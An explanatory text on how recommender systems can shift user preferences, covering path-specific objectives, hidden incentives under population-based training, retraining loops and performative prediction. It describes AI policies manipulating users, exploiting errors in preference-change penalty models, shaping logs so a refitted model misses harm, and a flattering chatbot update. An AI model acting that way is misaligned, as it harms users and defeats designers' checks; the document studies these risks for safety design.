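A designer can remove the reward a policy would gain by changing preferences, rather than penalizing the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method for what they call delicate states, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might qualify, since designers have no agreed way to rank them and may think it wrong to try.

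The method uses a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, its rewards and the relevant parts of the world, and arrows showing what affects what. A system can have an incentive to control a part of the world only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that part, to its reward. In a recommender, one chain runs from recommendations to preferences to clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its formal definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain passes through that outcome.

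Farquhar and colleagues cut the chain in the calculation that scores each action:

1. The designer chooses a default course for the delicate state, such as how preferences would develop under a trusted policy.
2. A simulation calculates how a proposed action would affect the rest of the world while the delicate state follows its default course.
3. The rewards in this simulation become the action's score.

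Ordinary training maximizes a reward *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the course of the user's preferences after action *a*. The path-specific objective replaces this with *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)), where *d* is the default action. Since *Z*(*d*) is the same for every proposed action, no action can score higher by changing the user's preferences.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this kind of method as hiding an incentive by optimizing in a deliberately inaccurate causal model. The inaccuracy is useful because it removes the benefit of changing preferences, whereas the inaccurate model in the displacement example removed only the drawback.

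Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to set the default course of preferences. The most principled is to simulate preferences under a trusted policy. If this is too difficult, the designer can use a simple rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them at their current values.

In the example that illustrates the method, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It has a long route and a short one, but a person is blocking the short one. The agent can shove the person into a river.

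| Action | Reward if the person is on the path | Reward if the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | 0, and the person goes into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If we instead treat the person's position as delicate, we calculate every score as if the person had stayed on the path. Barging then no longer opens the short way, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1.

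If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that took a random action 10 percent of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 points for each time it pushed the person in. The ordinary agent scored −1 after the same deduction.

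A designer could penalize barging here, because everyone can see that it is wrong. The path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody can write such a rule.

### A test with simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated news service. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had built it for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, to study recommenders that change their users. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a probability of clicking on each type of article, and a loyalty that determines how often users of that type visit.

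At each step, the program draws users according to their loyalty, and the recommender picks a type of article for each one. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Whether or not they click, users become more interested in the type of article they saw. Loyalty changes ten times as fast as interests.

The program trains a population of recommenders for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, it replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection can favour recommenders that have made their users more predictable. In the test, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a service may legitimately earn loyalty by being good. They calculated the scores used for selection as if interests had followed a default course.

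The test used 100 random seeds and three versions of the default course: fixed initial interests, interests under random recommendations, and a rule that slightly strengthened each user's interest in their favourite topic at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount, though random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Moving recommenders between groups of users, a method proposed by Krueger and colleagues, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

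None of the three versions noticeably affected how loyalty changed. Farquhar and colleagues wanted this result because it shows that the method can remove one incentive and leave another in place. But the method would have treated loyalty the same way if they had omitted loyalty by mistake.

Readers' interests still drifted under every version, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender changes their interests whether or not it benefits from the change. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows readers the same topics more often. The experiment supports the claim that removing the incentive reduces preference change, but it also shows that some of the change does not depend on the incentive.

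### Comparing the two designs

The causal design's main advantage is that it tolerates a bad estimate of the default course. Suppose the designer of the ice-cream agent wrongly sets the default position to "in the river". The agent then keeps trying the short way, which the person is still blocking. It gets nothing done, but it still has no reason to barge. Training can exploit errors in a penalty because they differ between actions. The causal design uses the same default course for every action, so training can't exploit errors in it by changing the person's preferences.

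This protection fails if the default course depends even indirectly on the system's action, because the incentive then returns. A bad estimate can also change people by accident. If a music service wrongly assumes that a listener will come to love jazz, it may play so much jazz that they do. Because the rest of the score still comes from a model, a policy could also exploit other errors, such as an overestimate of clicks.

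The causal design also doesn't solve displacement. If the designer names *x* as delicate but leaves out *y*, the design removes the gain from *x*, and the policy maximizes 3*y* − (*x*² + *y*²)/2. The solution is again *x* = 0 and *y* = 3, as with a penalty of 3. The only improvement is that the designer doesn't have to find the right weight. A recommender with no incentive to change preferences could still gain clicks by making people anxious, and their anxiety could then change their preferences.

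Naming the right variables is therefore essential, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into nodes. A penalty based on a learned model depends less on this. The 2022 experiment showed that a network can account for a variable nobody named, provided its causes appear in the log.

The two designs also differ in how they treat side effects. The causal design is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. They also describe an unstable case, in which the content a user finds most interesting also radicalizes them. A policy with no incentive to radicalize anyone would still recommend that content. A penalty would discourage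 the recommendation if the model predicted the change. Carroll and colleagues similarly objected in 2022 that recommenders that can't plan to manipulate users may still influence them in systematically undesirable ways.

Both designs still need a simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that the path-specific objective uses, because nobody can observe a user who receives one series of recommendations while their preferences develop as if they had received another. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation can calculate these effects, and that further assumptions may allow approximations where there is no simulation. *MONA* (2025) uses the same kind of diagram to show that an agent trained with a short horizon has no incentive to control any later state. That approach needs no default course, but it removes the incentive to plan for harmless long-term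 goals, such as earning a reader's loyalty.

A designer could combine the designs by training the policy with a path-specific objective and using the preference-dynamics model only to check the result for side effects. The model's errors could still make the check inaccurate, but training would not select for behaviour that exploits them. This advantage would shrink if the designer kept rejecting policies until one passed, because that also selects for policies the model scores well. The check would also miss influence through any channel the model leaves out.

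## When the policy produces the data its model is retrained on

A platform rarely trains a preference-dynamics model only once. New videos arrive and people's tastes change, so the designer refits the model to newer records every few weeks or months. By then, a policy trained against the old model has determined what those records contain. The cycle has five steps:

1. The policy chooses what to show each user.
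2. Users pick items, and their preferences may change.
3. The log records the lists and the choices, but not the preferences or how users would have responded to other lists.
4. The designer refits the model to the log.
5. The designer trains a new policy against the refitted model and deploys it.

### Records that depend on the policy

Only items that a recommender shows can receive feedback. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes how training on this feedback makes the model's data less representative, and how testing on it hides the problem because the test data have the same gaps. The review distinguishes this loop from the one in which recommendations change users' preferences. Both loops are a problem for a preference-dynamics model, since it learns how people change from records that a recommender selected.

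In one set of medical records, asthmatic patients misleadingly appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital gave these patients less care because a model trained on the records rated them low-risk, it would harm them.

A recommender can create similarly misleading records about preferences without being rewarded for doing so. Suppose it learns that provocative political clips get the most clicks from people who have enjoyed them for years, so it shows the clips mainly to them. Their settled tastes barely change, and a model trained on this log without data on how long they have held those tastes will predict that the clips barely change anyone's.

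Simulations suggest that loops of this kind can distort data even from a fair start. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a case study with two groups of users, in which a new user replaces each one who leaves. The platform settled into a state biased against one group, although that group wasn't underrepresented at first.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) cite earlier simulations of such loops, which relied on hand-written rules for user behaviour. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) concluded that training on data shaped by past recommendations makes users' behaviour more alike and recommendations less useful. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what they call degenerate feedback loops.

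More recent simulations start from real purchase records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, periodically retrained several recommenders on Amazon data. Individual customers bought a wider variety of products over time, but purchases overall became concentrated on a few popular ones. With some recommenders, customers' purchases also became more alike. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, extended the work to music streaming, with less uniform results. Greater use of recommendations could again diversify what individuals consumed. Popular items often gained, but the effect on overall demand depended on the recommender and the market.

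These studies measure consumption, so they can't show whether anyone's tastes changed. They suggest that a designer who checks one customer at a time could see each customer's consumption grow more varied even as the log as a whole covers less popular items more thinly.

### A reward for shaping the next model

The loop becomes more dangerous if a policy can score higher by influencing what the next model learns. In the provocative clips example, suppose the designer refits the model after one cycle, using only the latest data. One policy shows the clips to everyone in both cycles. Another shows them only to people with settled tastes in the first cycle and to everyone in the second.

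| Who sees the clips | Score in cycle 1 | Score in cycle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in both cycles | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 12 |
| People with settled tastes, then everyone | 7 − 2 = 5 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 15 |

Each score is engagement minus the penalty for predicted preference change. The selective policy scores one point less in the first cycle, but its log contains no one whose tastes changed, so the refitted model predicts no change in the second cycle. Training that counts only the first cycle favours showing the clips to everyone. If the designer selects policies by their total over both cycles, the selective policy wins. Four of the five extra points in its second cycle come from a false prediction.

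A platform can create this reward unintentionally. Even if each policy trains on a one-day horizon, a company that runs several recommenders for months and keeps the one with the best results is selecting for performance across later retraining cycles. Better data about these clips would correct the misleading log in either case, but where selection rewards misleading logs, it can favour another way of producing them.

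### How a change in training can reveal an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. For example, a program that predicts car crashes causes such a shift, and a good one, if drivers avoid collisions because of its warnings. If the program learned from summer data and its input changes when it snows, the shift is not auto-induced.

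A news recommender can change who visits, for example by driving away moderate readers, or change what a given reader likes. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, and a recommender scored on accuracy gains as much when readers become more predictable as when it gets better at predicting them.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that exists from one that a training method responds to. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the training method would not learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Myopic training can hide an incentive to change users, because the benefit arrives only in later steps. The incentive is still present, and a different training method might reveal it.

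The news simulation tested population-based training, in which copies of the best learners periodically replace the worst. Even if each learner is fully myopic, the replacement step can favour those that have benefited from their own earlier behaviour.

They built two very simple tests, so that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive its training revealed. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

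| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediate reward than cooperating, but constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0. The agents trained only on immediate reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects and fails if it cooperates, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

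In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero. If its predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best prediction would be zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero at the next step. With a variance of *v* for the first number and 1 for the second, always predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of *v* + 1 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number every time gives an error of about 1.25. This lowers the long-run error if *v* is more than about 0.25, although it always raises the expected error of the current prediction.

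Learners trained without population-based training almost always passed both tests, but large populations trained with it often failed. Failures became more common as the population grew and as replacement became more frequent. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects, since a large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that does well by investing in its future, and frequent replacement gives that learner more chances to spread.

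Agents sometimes failed even when replacement happened after every step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection can also pick up a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to be in the better situation and receive a higher reward. They found some support for this with myopic Q-learning, which has no replacement step. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when they chose starting conditions that favoured cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

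### The recommender experiment

Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training in their simulated news service. They compared 20 runs with the replacement step to 20 without it. Each recommender trained only to predict the next click.

Replacement made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift earlier and further, and the mix of visitors changed faster. After a few hundred steps, nearly all visits typically came from a single type of user.

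More accurate recommenders change users faster in this simulation anyway, so it is fairer to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with replacement caused less shift than the others below about 60 percent accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

The experiment shows that an incentive can start to affect behaviour when a designer changes the training procedure but not the score. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform, because Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, and their results held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. The simulation also had no preference-dynamics model and no penalty, so it didn't test whether selection would favour misleading a later model.

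Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the replacement step is less likely to favour it. In the simple tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

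Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news service. Krueger and colleagues believe it doesn't suit that setting, because users in different copies become different and need different recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues point out that learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to influence users but doesn't remove it. In their own test, swapping eventually increased drift because it made the recommenders more accurate, apparently by preventing them from fitting one group of users too closely.

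The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which would be difficult to arrange on a real platform. The company would need many groups of users who rarely talk to people in other groups.

### Why retraining often helps

There is a good argument that retraining solves more problems than it creates. A policy that exploits an error has to produce the behaviour that the model misjudges. If it does so with real users, their responses enter the log, and the refitted model can learn from them. The designer then has the most new data about the error that the policy exploited.

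In the example of the video service with a provocativeness setting from 0 to 5, one retraining could correct the model's mistake. The model had data only for settings up to 2, which is the best setting, and it wrongly predicted that a setting of 5 would shift preferences by 0.5. After a cycle at 5, the designer finds that the real shift was 2.0. If the refitted model uses a straight line between the known shifts at 2 and 5, it predicts an extra shift of 0.6 for each step above 2. The predicted score now decreases as the setting rises above 2, so the next policy chooses 2.

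Suppose a model overrates *n* kinds of behaviour, and each cycle exposes and corrects one of these errors without creating new ones. After at most *n* cycles, the policy has no overrated behaviour left to choose. This is consistent with the robot experiments by Janner and colleagues, in which learning went well while the method kept collecting data under the current policy.

People must live through each mistake before retraining can correct it. With monthly retraining, correcting 24 overrated behaviours could take two years, and a video service or chatbot may have far more.

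The refitted model also needs to be flexible enough to use the new data. If the designer of the video service fits a straight line through zero, and the log has equal amounts of data at 0, 1, 2 and 5, the best-fitting slope is 0.35. The predicted score is then *a* − 4(0.35*a*) = −0.4*a*, so the policy chooses 0. Choosing 0 is safe but worse than choosing 2, and the log will now contain only data from 0.

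### Errors that keep the policy away

Retraining on new data corrects the model's errors only for the options the policy chose. Suppose a documentary series has a true score of 8, but the model wrongly predicts that it will transform its viewers and scores it at 3. The model correctly scores a quiz show at 5, but scores a series of angry clips at 9 when their true score is 2. The first policy shows the angry clips, and retraining lowers their score to 2. The next policy shows the quiz show, and so does every policy after it. Nobody watches the documentary, so retraining never corrects its score, even though it was the best choice.

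Retraining therefore tends to remove overestimates and leave underestimates. In the earlier bound on the designer's loss, it reduces the model's overestimate of the chosen policy but not its underestimate of the best one. With a penalty on preference change, the remaining errors are usually the less harmful kind, since they lead the policy to avoid content instead of manipulating people with it. But if these errors rule out enough content, users see a narrower selection and may come to prefer what remains.

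### Changes that choices don't show

Retraining also assumes that the log would reveal a change in preferences, but different preferences can produce the same choices. The choice model from the 2022 experiment makes it easy to construct a case. When a list contains equal amounts of two items, the odds that a user picks the first over the second are

e^(*β* × difference in value)

where *β* is again the consistency of the user's choices. Suppose a user values political clips one unit more than comedy and has a *β* of 2. The odds are e² to 1, so they pick politics about 88 percent of the time. After a month of late-night viewing, they value political clips two units more than comedy, but they also choose more carelessly, and *β* has fallen to 1. The odds are still e² to 1.

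This preference has doubled in strength, but the choices look the same. If the model assumes that *β* stays at 2, refitting it to any number of such choices will wrongly show no change. A policy can exploit this error in every cycle without producing the data that would expose it. Varying the lists wouldn't help in this example, because every difference in value has doubled while *β* has halved. The designer would need other evidence, such as surveys or how much effort people make to find political content.

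### A baseline that moves with the users

Even a model that measures preferences perfectly can miss a large change if the baseline for comparison also changes. Suppose the designer allows a policy to move users by at most 0.1 from the current estimate of their natural preferences. At the end of each cycle, the designer refits the model to recent data, and the users' shifted preferences become the new estimate.

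| Cycle | Baseline at the start | Users at the end | Measured shift | Shift from original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

After ten cycles, users have moved by 1.0, although no measured shift exceeded 0.1. Each policy stayed within the limit, and the total shift did not require any policy to have an incentive that extended beyond its own cycle.

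The total is this large because every policy pushes in the same direction, which is likely if the same tastes remain easier to serve. If each cycle's direction were random, users would typically end up only about 0.3 from where they started. Each refit may also move the baseline by only a fraction *r* of the measured shift, in which case the total after *n* cycles is 0.1 + 0.1*r*(*n* − 1). If *r* is one half, users move by 0.55 in ten cycles, still more than five times the limit.

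A real baseline could move like this because the people in the log have already been exposed to earlier policies. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that those policies have already biased these users and may have pushed their preferences to extremes. A forecast that starts from users' present preferences will therefore miss some harmful effects, so their method infers each person's initial preferences.

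That inference should slow the movement of the baseline, but it depends on old records. If the platform keeps only a year of data, the earliest preferences it can estimate well are from a year ago, and those already reflect any earlier influence. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, warns that auto-induced shift can deepen over repeated training on altered preference data.

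A designer could instead save the first estimate of users' preferences and limit the total shift from it. But if tastes would have moved by 0.05 per cycle without the policy, they would have moved by 0.5 after ten cycles, and a total limit of 0.1 would reward the policy for holding tastes back. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study retraining when the deployed model and outside causes both change the population.

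### When people endorse the change

Asking people what they want at each retraining doesn't necessarily solve this. Carroll and colleagues (2024) considered systems that learn a person's reward function at the start and then optimize it. They argue that periodically relearning the function may not prevent lock-in, because the person may simply say they prefer to stay as they are.

Suppose an error in the learned model leads a policy to turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist, although his initial preferences were against it. At the next retraining, he truthfully gives conspiracy content a high score, so the new system keeps showing it to him. The refitted model describes Bob correctly, but retraining on his new preferences helps preserve the change that the earlier error caused.

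More frequent retraining would help if Bob lost interest in conspiracy theories by chance. A system still using his old scores would try to convert him back, but retraining before it succeeded would record his new view. If he stays converted to conspiracy theories, however, asking him more often produces the same answer.

One could argue that the designer should respect Bob's current wishes, whatever their origin. People often adopt new values through outside influence and are glad of it, and a system that held everyone to their earlier views would be oppressive. This is a reasonable objection to treating re-endorsement as proof of manipulation, but Bob's endorsement can't show that the change was acceptable either, since he would endorse a bad conversion as well as a good one. An older record of his preferences would at least show the designer that something had changed.

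ChatGPT offers a limited parallel. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that the update's changes together had probably weakened the signal that had kept such behaviour in check. The ratings measured approval, not preference change, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe a model of users' preferences or a policy that shaped its successor's data. The case supports the narrower point that feedback from real users can favour behaviour the designer doesn't want, so fresh data don't automatically correct a model. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues had described a similar risk, in which training on people's judgements of responses leads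 a language model to win approval through flattery or by hiding information.

### Random recommendations and held-out users

A designer can reduce the policy's influence on part of the log by occasionally recommending items at random. The resulting data can show that items the model wrongly judged harmful, such as the documentary, are harmless. Random recommendations also show provocative clips to people who wouldn't normally receive them, so the model can learn how those people respond. The policy can't choose these items, but the responses still come from people it has influenced.

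In the KuaiRand data, the average watch ratio was 0.34 for ordinary recommendations and 0.13 for random ones. If those averages held, making 1 percent of recommendations random would reduce the average watch ratio by roughly 0.6 percent, and making 10 percent random would reduce it by roughly 6 percent.

Random recommendations can cover single items with fairly few insertions. KuaiRand drew its random videos from a pool of 7,583, so collecting 100 reactions to each would take about 758,000 insertions. But preference change may depend on the sequence of videos people watch, and collecting 100 reactions to every ordered pair would take about 5.8 billion insertions. Covering all longer sequences is impractical, so a model still has to generalize from the sequences in its training data.

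The designer can get evidence about long-term effects by randomly assigning some new users to a safe policy and keeping them there while everyone else uses the changing recommender. If preferences vary between people with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer can measure them, the average of a held-out group of 1,000 would have a standard error of about 0.03. That is small enough to detect a shift of 0.1 after one cycle in most cases, and a total shift of 1.0 after ten cycles would be unmistakable.

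The group must stay the same throughout. If the designer picks a new group from current users at the start of each cycle, its members will already have moved with everyone else, and each comparison will again show a shift of only 0.1.

The designer can't compare the groups using ordinary clicks, because the groups see different items. The designer could periodically show both groups the same varied list and compare their choices, and use surveys to detect changes that choices don't reveal. Even then, the safe policy and friends who use the ordinary recommender will have influenced the held-out users.

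Giving a held-out 1 percent of users entirely random recommendations would reduce the platform's total watching by about as much as making 1 percent of everyone's recommendations random. But the whole reduction would come from the held-out users, who would watch about 62 percent less. Many would probably leave, and those who stayed might be unusually patient or have unusual tastes, which would bias the comparison. A better safe policy would keep more of them but also influence them more.

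Both methods also raise an ethical problem, because random recommendations can expose people to the content that the designer fears will harm them. The designer can remove the most dangerous items from the random pool. The log will then contain little data about those items, so the policy shouldn't be allowed to recommend them either.

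## Models that go out of date once the system is deployed

A preference-dynamics model can be accurate when a system launches and wrong a few months later, even if nobody has trained a policy against it. The people it describes may have changed for reasons unrelated to the system, or the launch may have changed who uses the system or how users respond to it.

### Why an accurate model becomes stale

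Some changes would happen even if the system were never deployed. An election campaign might make people's political tastes easier to shift for a few months, so a model fitted to a quiet year would underestimate the effect of political videos. People who are used to warm chatbots from other companies may also react differently to a warm reply, even if the designer's own chatbot has stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings rose by about 0.95 points a year.

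Deployment can also change who uses the system. Suppose 80 percent of a video service's users have settled tastes, which a month of provocative clips shifts by 0.1, and the other 20 percent are impressionable and shift by 0.5. The average shift is 0.18. If the clips then drive away settled users until only 40 percent of the remaining users are settled, the average rises to 0.34, although no individual responds differently. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups will still predict 0.18.

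*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) analyses a related process, in which the mix of user groups changes with how accurately the system predicts each group. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, nearly all visits eventually came from one type of reader. Both results come from models, and there seem to be no published platform data on this cause.

Finally, the same users may respond differently after a while. They get bored with things they used to enjoy, lose trust in the system, or work out how it learns and change their behaviour to influence it.

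### How optimization makes a stale model dangerous

An out-of-date model overestimates some preference shifts and underestimates others, and these errors may cancel out until someone trains a new policy. Suppose a video service launches with an even mix of sport and politics, and its model correctly predicts that each will shift users' preferences by 0.3. A year later, sport shifts them by only 0.1 and politics by 0.5. The score is engagement minus 4 points per unit of shift.

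| Content | Engagement | Predicted shift | True shift | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Politics | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Even mixture | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The even mixture still has a value gap of zero, so a check on the existing policy would find nothing wrong. But a new policy trained against the year-old model will show only politics, with a value gap of 0.8 and a true score 1.4 points below sport's. Training against an up-to-date model would have produced a policy that shows sport, so this is exploitation as defined earlier. If a company updates its policy every week but its model every year, each weekly update is another chance for the policy to exploit errors like this one.

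### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a theory of models that change the population they describe. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it less likely to come true. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of Germany's public employment service, where people predicted to be unemployed for a long time are more likely to get training, which may help them find work sooner.

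Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters *θ*. They then define two properties:

- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is.
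- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model's deployment produces. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model.

Suppose a company repeatedly retrains its model to minimize the loss on the data produced by the previous version. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

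The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the distribution moves per unit change in the model's parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity *γ* is the minimum rate at which the loss function curves upward, so a high value means that one model fits the data clearly better than the others. The smoothness constant *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

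A shift in the data moves the best model by at most *β*/*γ* times the size of the shift. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero. The condition can't be relaxed in general, because when any of the assumptions fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

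### An example of retraining

A service might predict how many hours of angry political videos its users want each week. It shows more of them when its prediction *q* is higher, and this exposure changes the average number of hours users want to 1 + *sq*. The loss is the squared error, (*y* − *q*)², where *y* is the true number of hours. Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *y*), which changes by 2 for each unit of change in *q* or *y*. Both *β* and *γ* are therefore 2, and the condition for convergence is *s* < 1.

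The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the data, so each retraining replaces *q* with 1 + *sq*.

| Number of retrainings | Prediction if *s* = 0.5 | Prediction if *s* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| Limit | 2 | None |

With *s* = 0.5, each retraining halves the remaining distance to 2, but with *s* = 1.2, the predictions grow without limit. Real viewing would level off eventually, since a week has only 168 hours, but retraining doesn't stop the growth before then.

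Users who react against predictions can also prevent retraining from converging. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction then switches between 0 and 1, forever.

Adding a penalty for large predictions to the loss can make retraining converge, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest this for losses that aren't strongly convex. In the video example with *s* = 1.2, adding 0.5*q*² to the loss makes the predictions settle at 3.33 hours. But users then want 5 hours, so the stable prediction is a third too low. If the model were predicting preference change, a policy could exploit this kind of error.

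### A stable model can describe people it has made worse off

When *s* = 0.5, the stable prediction of 2 hours is correct on average, and retraining leaves it unchanged. But users want twice as much angry video as they would have wanted with a prediction of zero. If that is bad for them, the model has made them worse off even though it is stable and accurate. The definition of stability does not compare users with how they would otherwise have been.

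*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it. In the video example, retraining at the stable point has no effect, while deployment has added one hour a week.

Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* uses a simple model of taste to show how easily recommendations can change a person's preferences. Each recommendation moves the person's preferences towards the item if they like it and away from it if they dislike it. Their rating of an item is the cosine of the angle between their preferences and the item, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, plus noise. Suppose the angle is 60 degrees, which gives a rating of 0.5 before noise, and the step size, which sets how strongly each recommendation affects the person, is 0.1. After 20 recommendations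 of the same item, the angle is about 14 degrees and the rating is 0.97. If the person dislikes the item at first, the recommender can switch to its opposite. It can therefore get high ratings while learning almost nothing about the person, because their preferences move towards whatever it chose. The paper also shows that randomized recommendations can keep preferences where they are if the catalogue is varied enough.

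Aiming for performative optimality can be worse. Another example from Perdomo and colleagues can describe two groups of users who choose between politics and comedy. With no influence from the model, one group would choose politics 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. With a moderate performative effect, the stable model correctly predicts 75 percent for the first group. The optimal model predicts 83 percent, but the group then chooses politics 77 percent of the time. Despite this error in the group's average, the optimal model's loss is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated prediction has made individual choices more predictable.

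Minimizing a preference-dynamics model's error after deployment could therefore create a new incentive to change people. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the population responds only slightly to the deployed model, so the incentive matters most where people are easiest to influence.

### Populations that respond gradually

So far, users have responded to each model immediately. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model. Their condition for convergence is stricter:

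*ε* < *γ*/(*γ* + *β*)

For the squared error, this means *ε* must be below 0.5 instead of 1. In their example, each new outcome is 1 + *ε* × (previous outcome) + *ε* × (prediction). If *ε* = 0.6, retraining from a prediction of 1 gives 2.2, then 3.64, the same growing sequence as before. The prediction's influence builds up because some of each round's effect carries over to the next. If the company never retrained, raising the prediction by one unit would eventually raise the outcome by *ε*/(1 − *ε*), which is 1.5 units here.

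A gradual response can also make a large effect look small. In the video service example with *s* = 0.5, users might move only a fifth of the way towards their full response each month. They start out wanting 1 hour, so the first prediction is 1 hour. That prediction would eventually raise the average to 1.5 hours, but after a month the average is only 1.1 hours, so a one-month trial would show just a fifth of the effect. If the company retrains every month, no prediction is wrong by more than 0.1 hours, yet users still end up wanting 2 hours.

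One response is to wait for the population to settle before retraining. Brown and colleagues compared this with immediate retraining in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records. They divided applicants into three equal groups that learned about changes in the lending rule at different speeds and adjusted their applications. Immediate retraining always converged sooner, but waiting required fewer retrainings unless applicants responded very strongly. For a preference penalty, waiting gives a better estimate of the full effect but leaves users exposed to a bad policy for longer.

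Brown and colleagues caution that it is hard to verify whether a real population follows a fixed rule, and even harder to measure its sensitivity. Retraining works in theory if people respond weakly enough, but a platform can't use the theory to determine whether they do.

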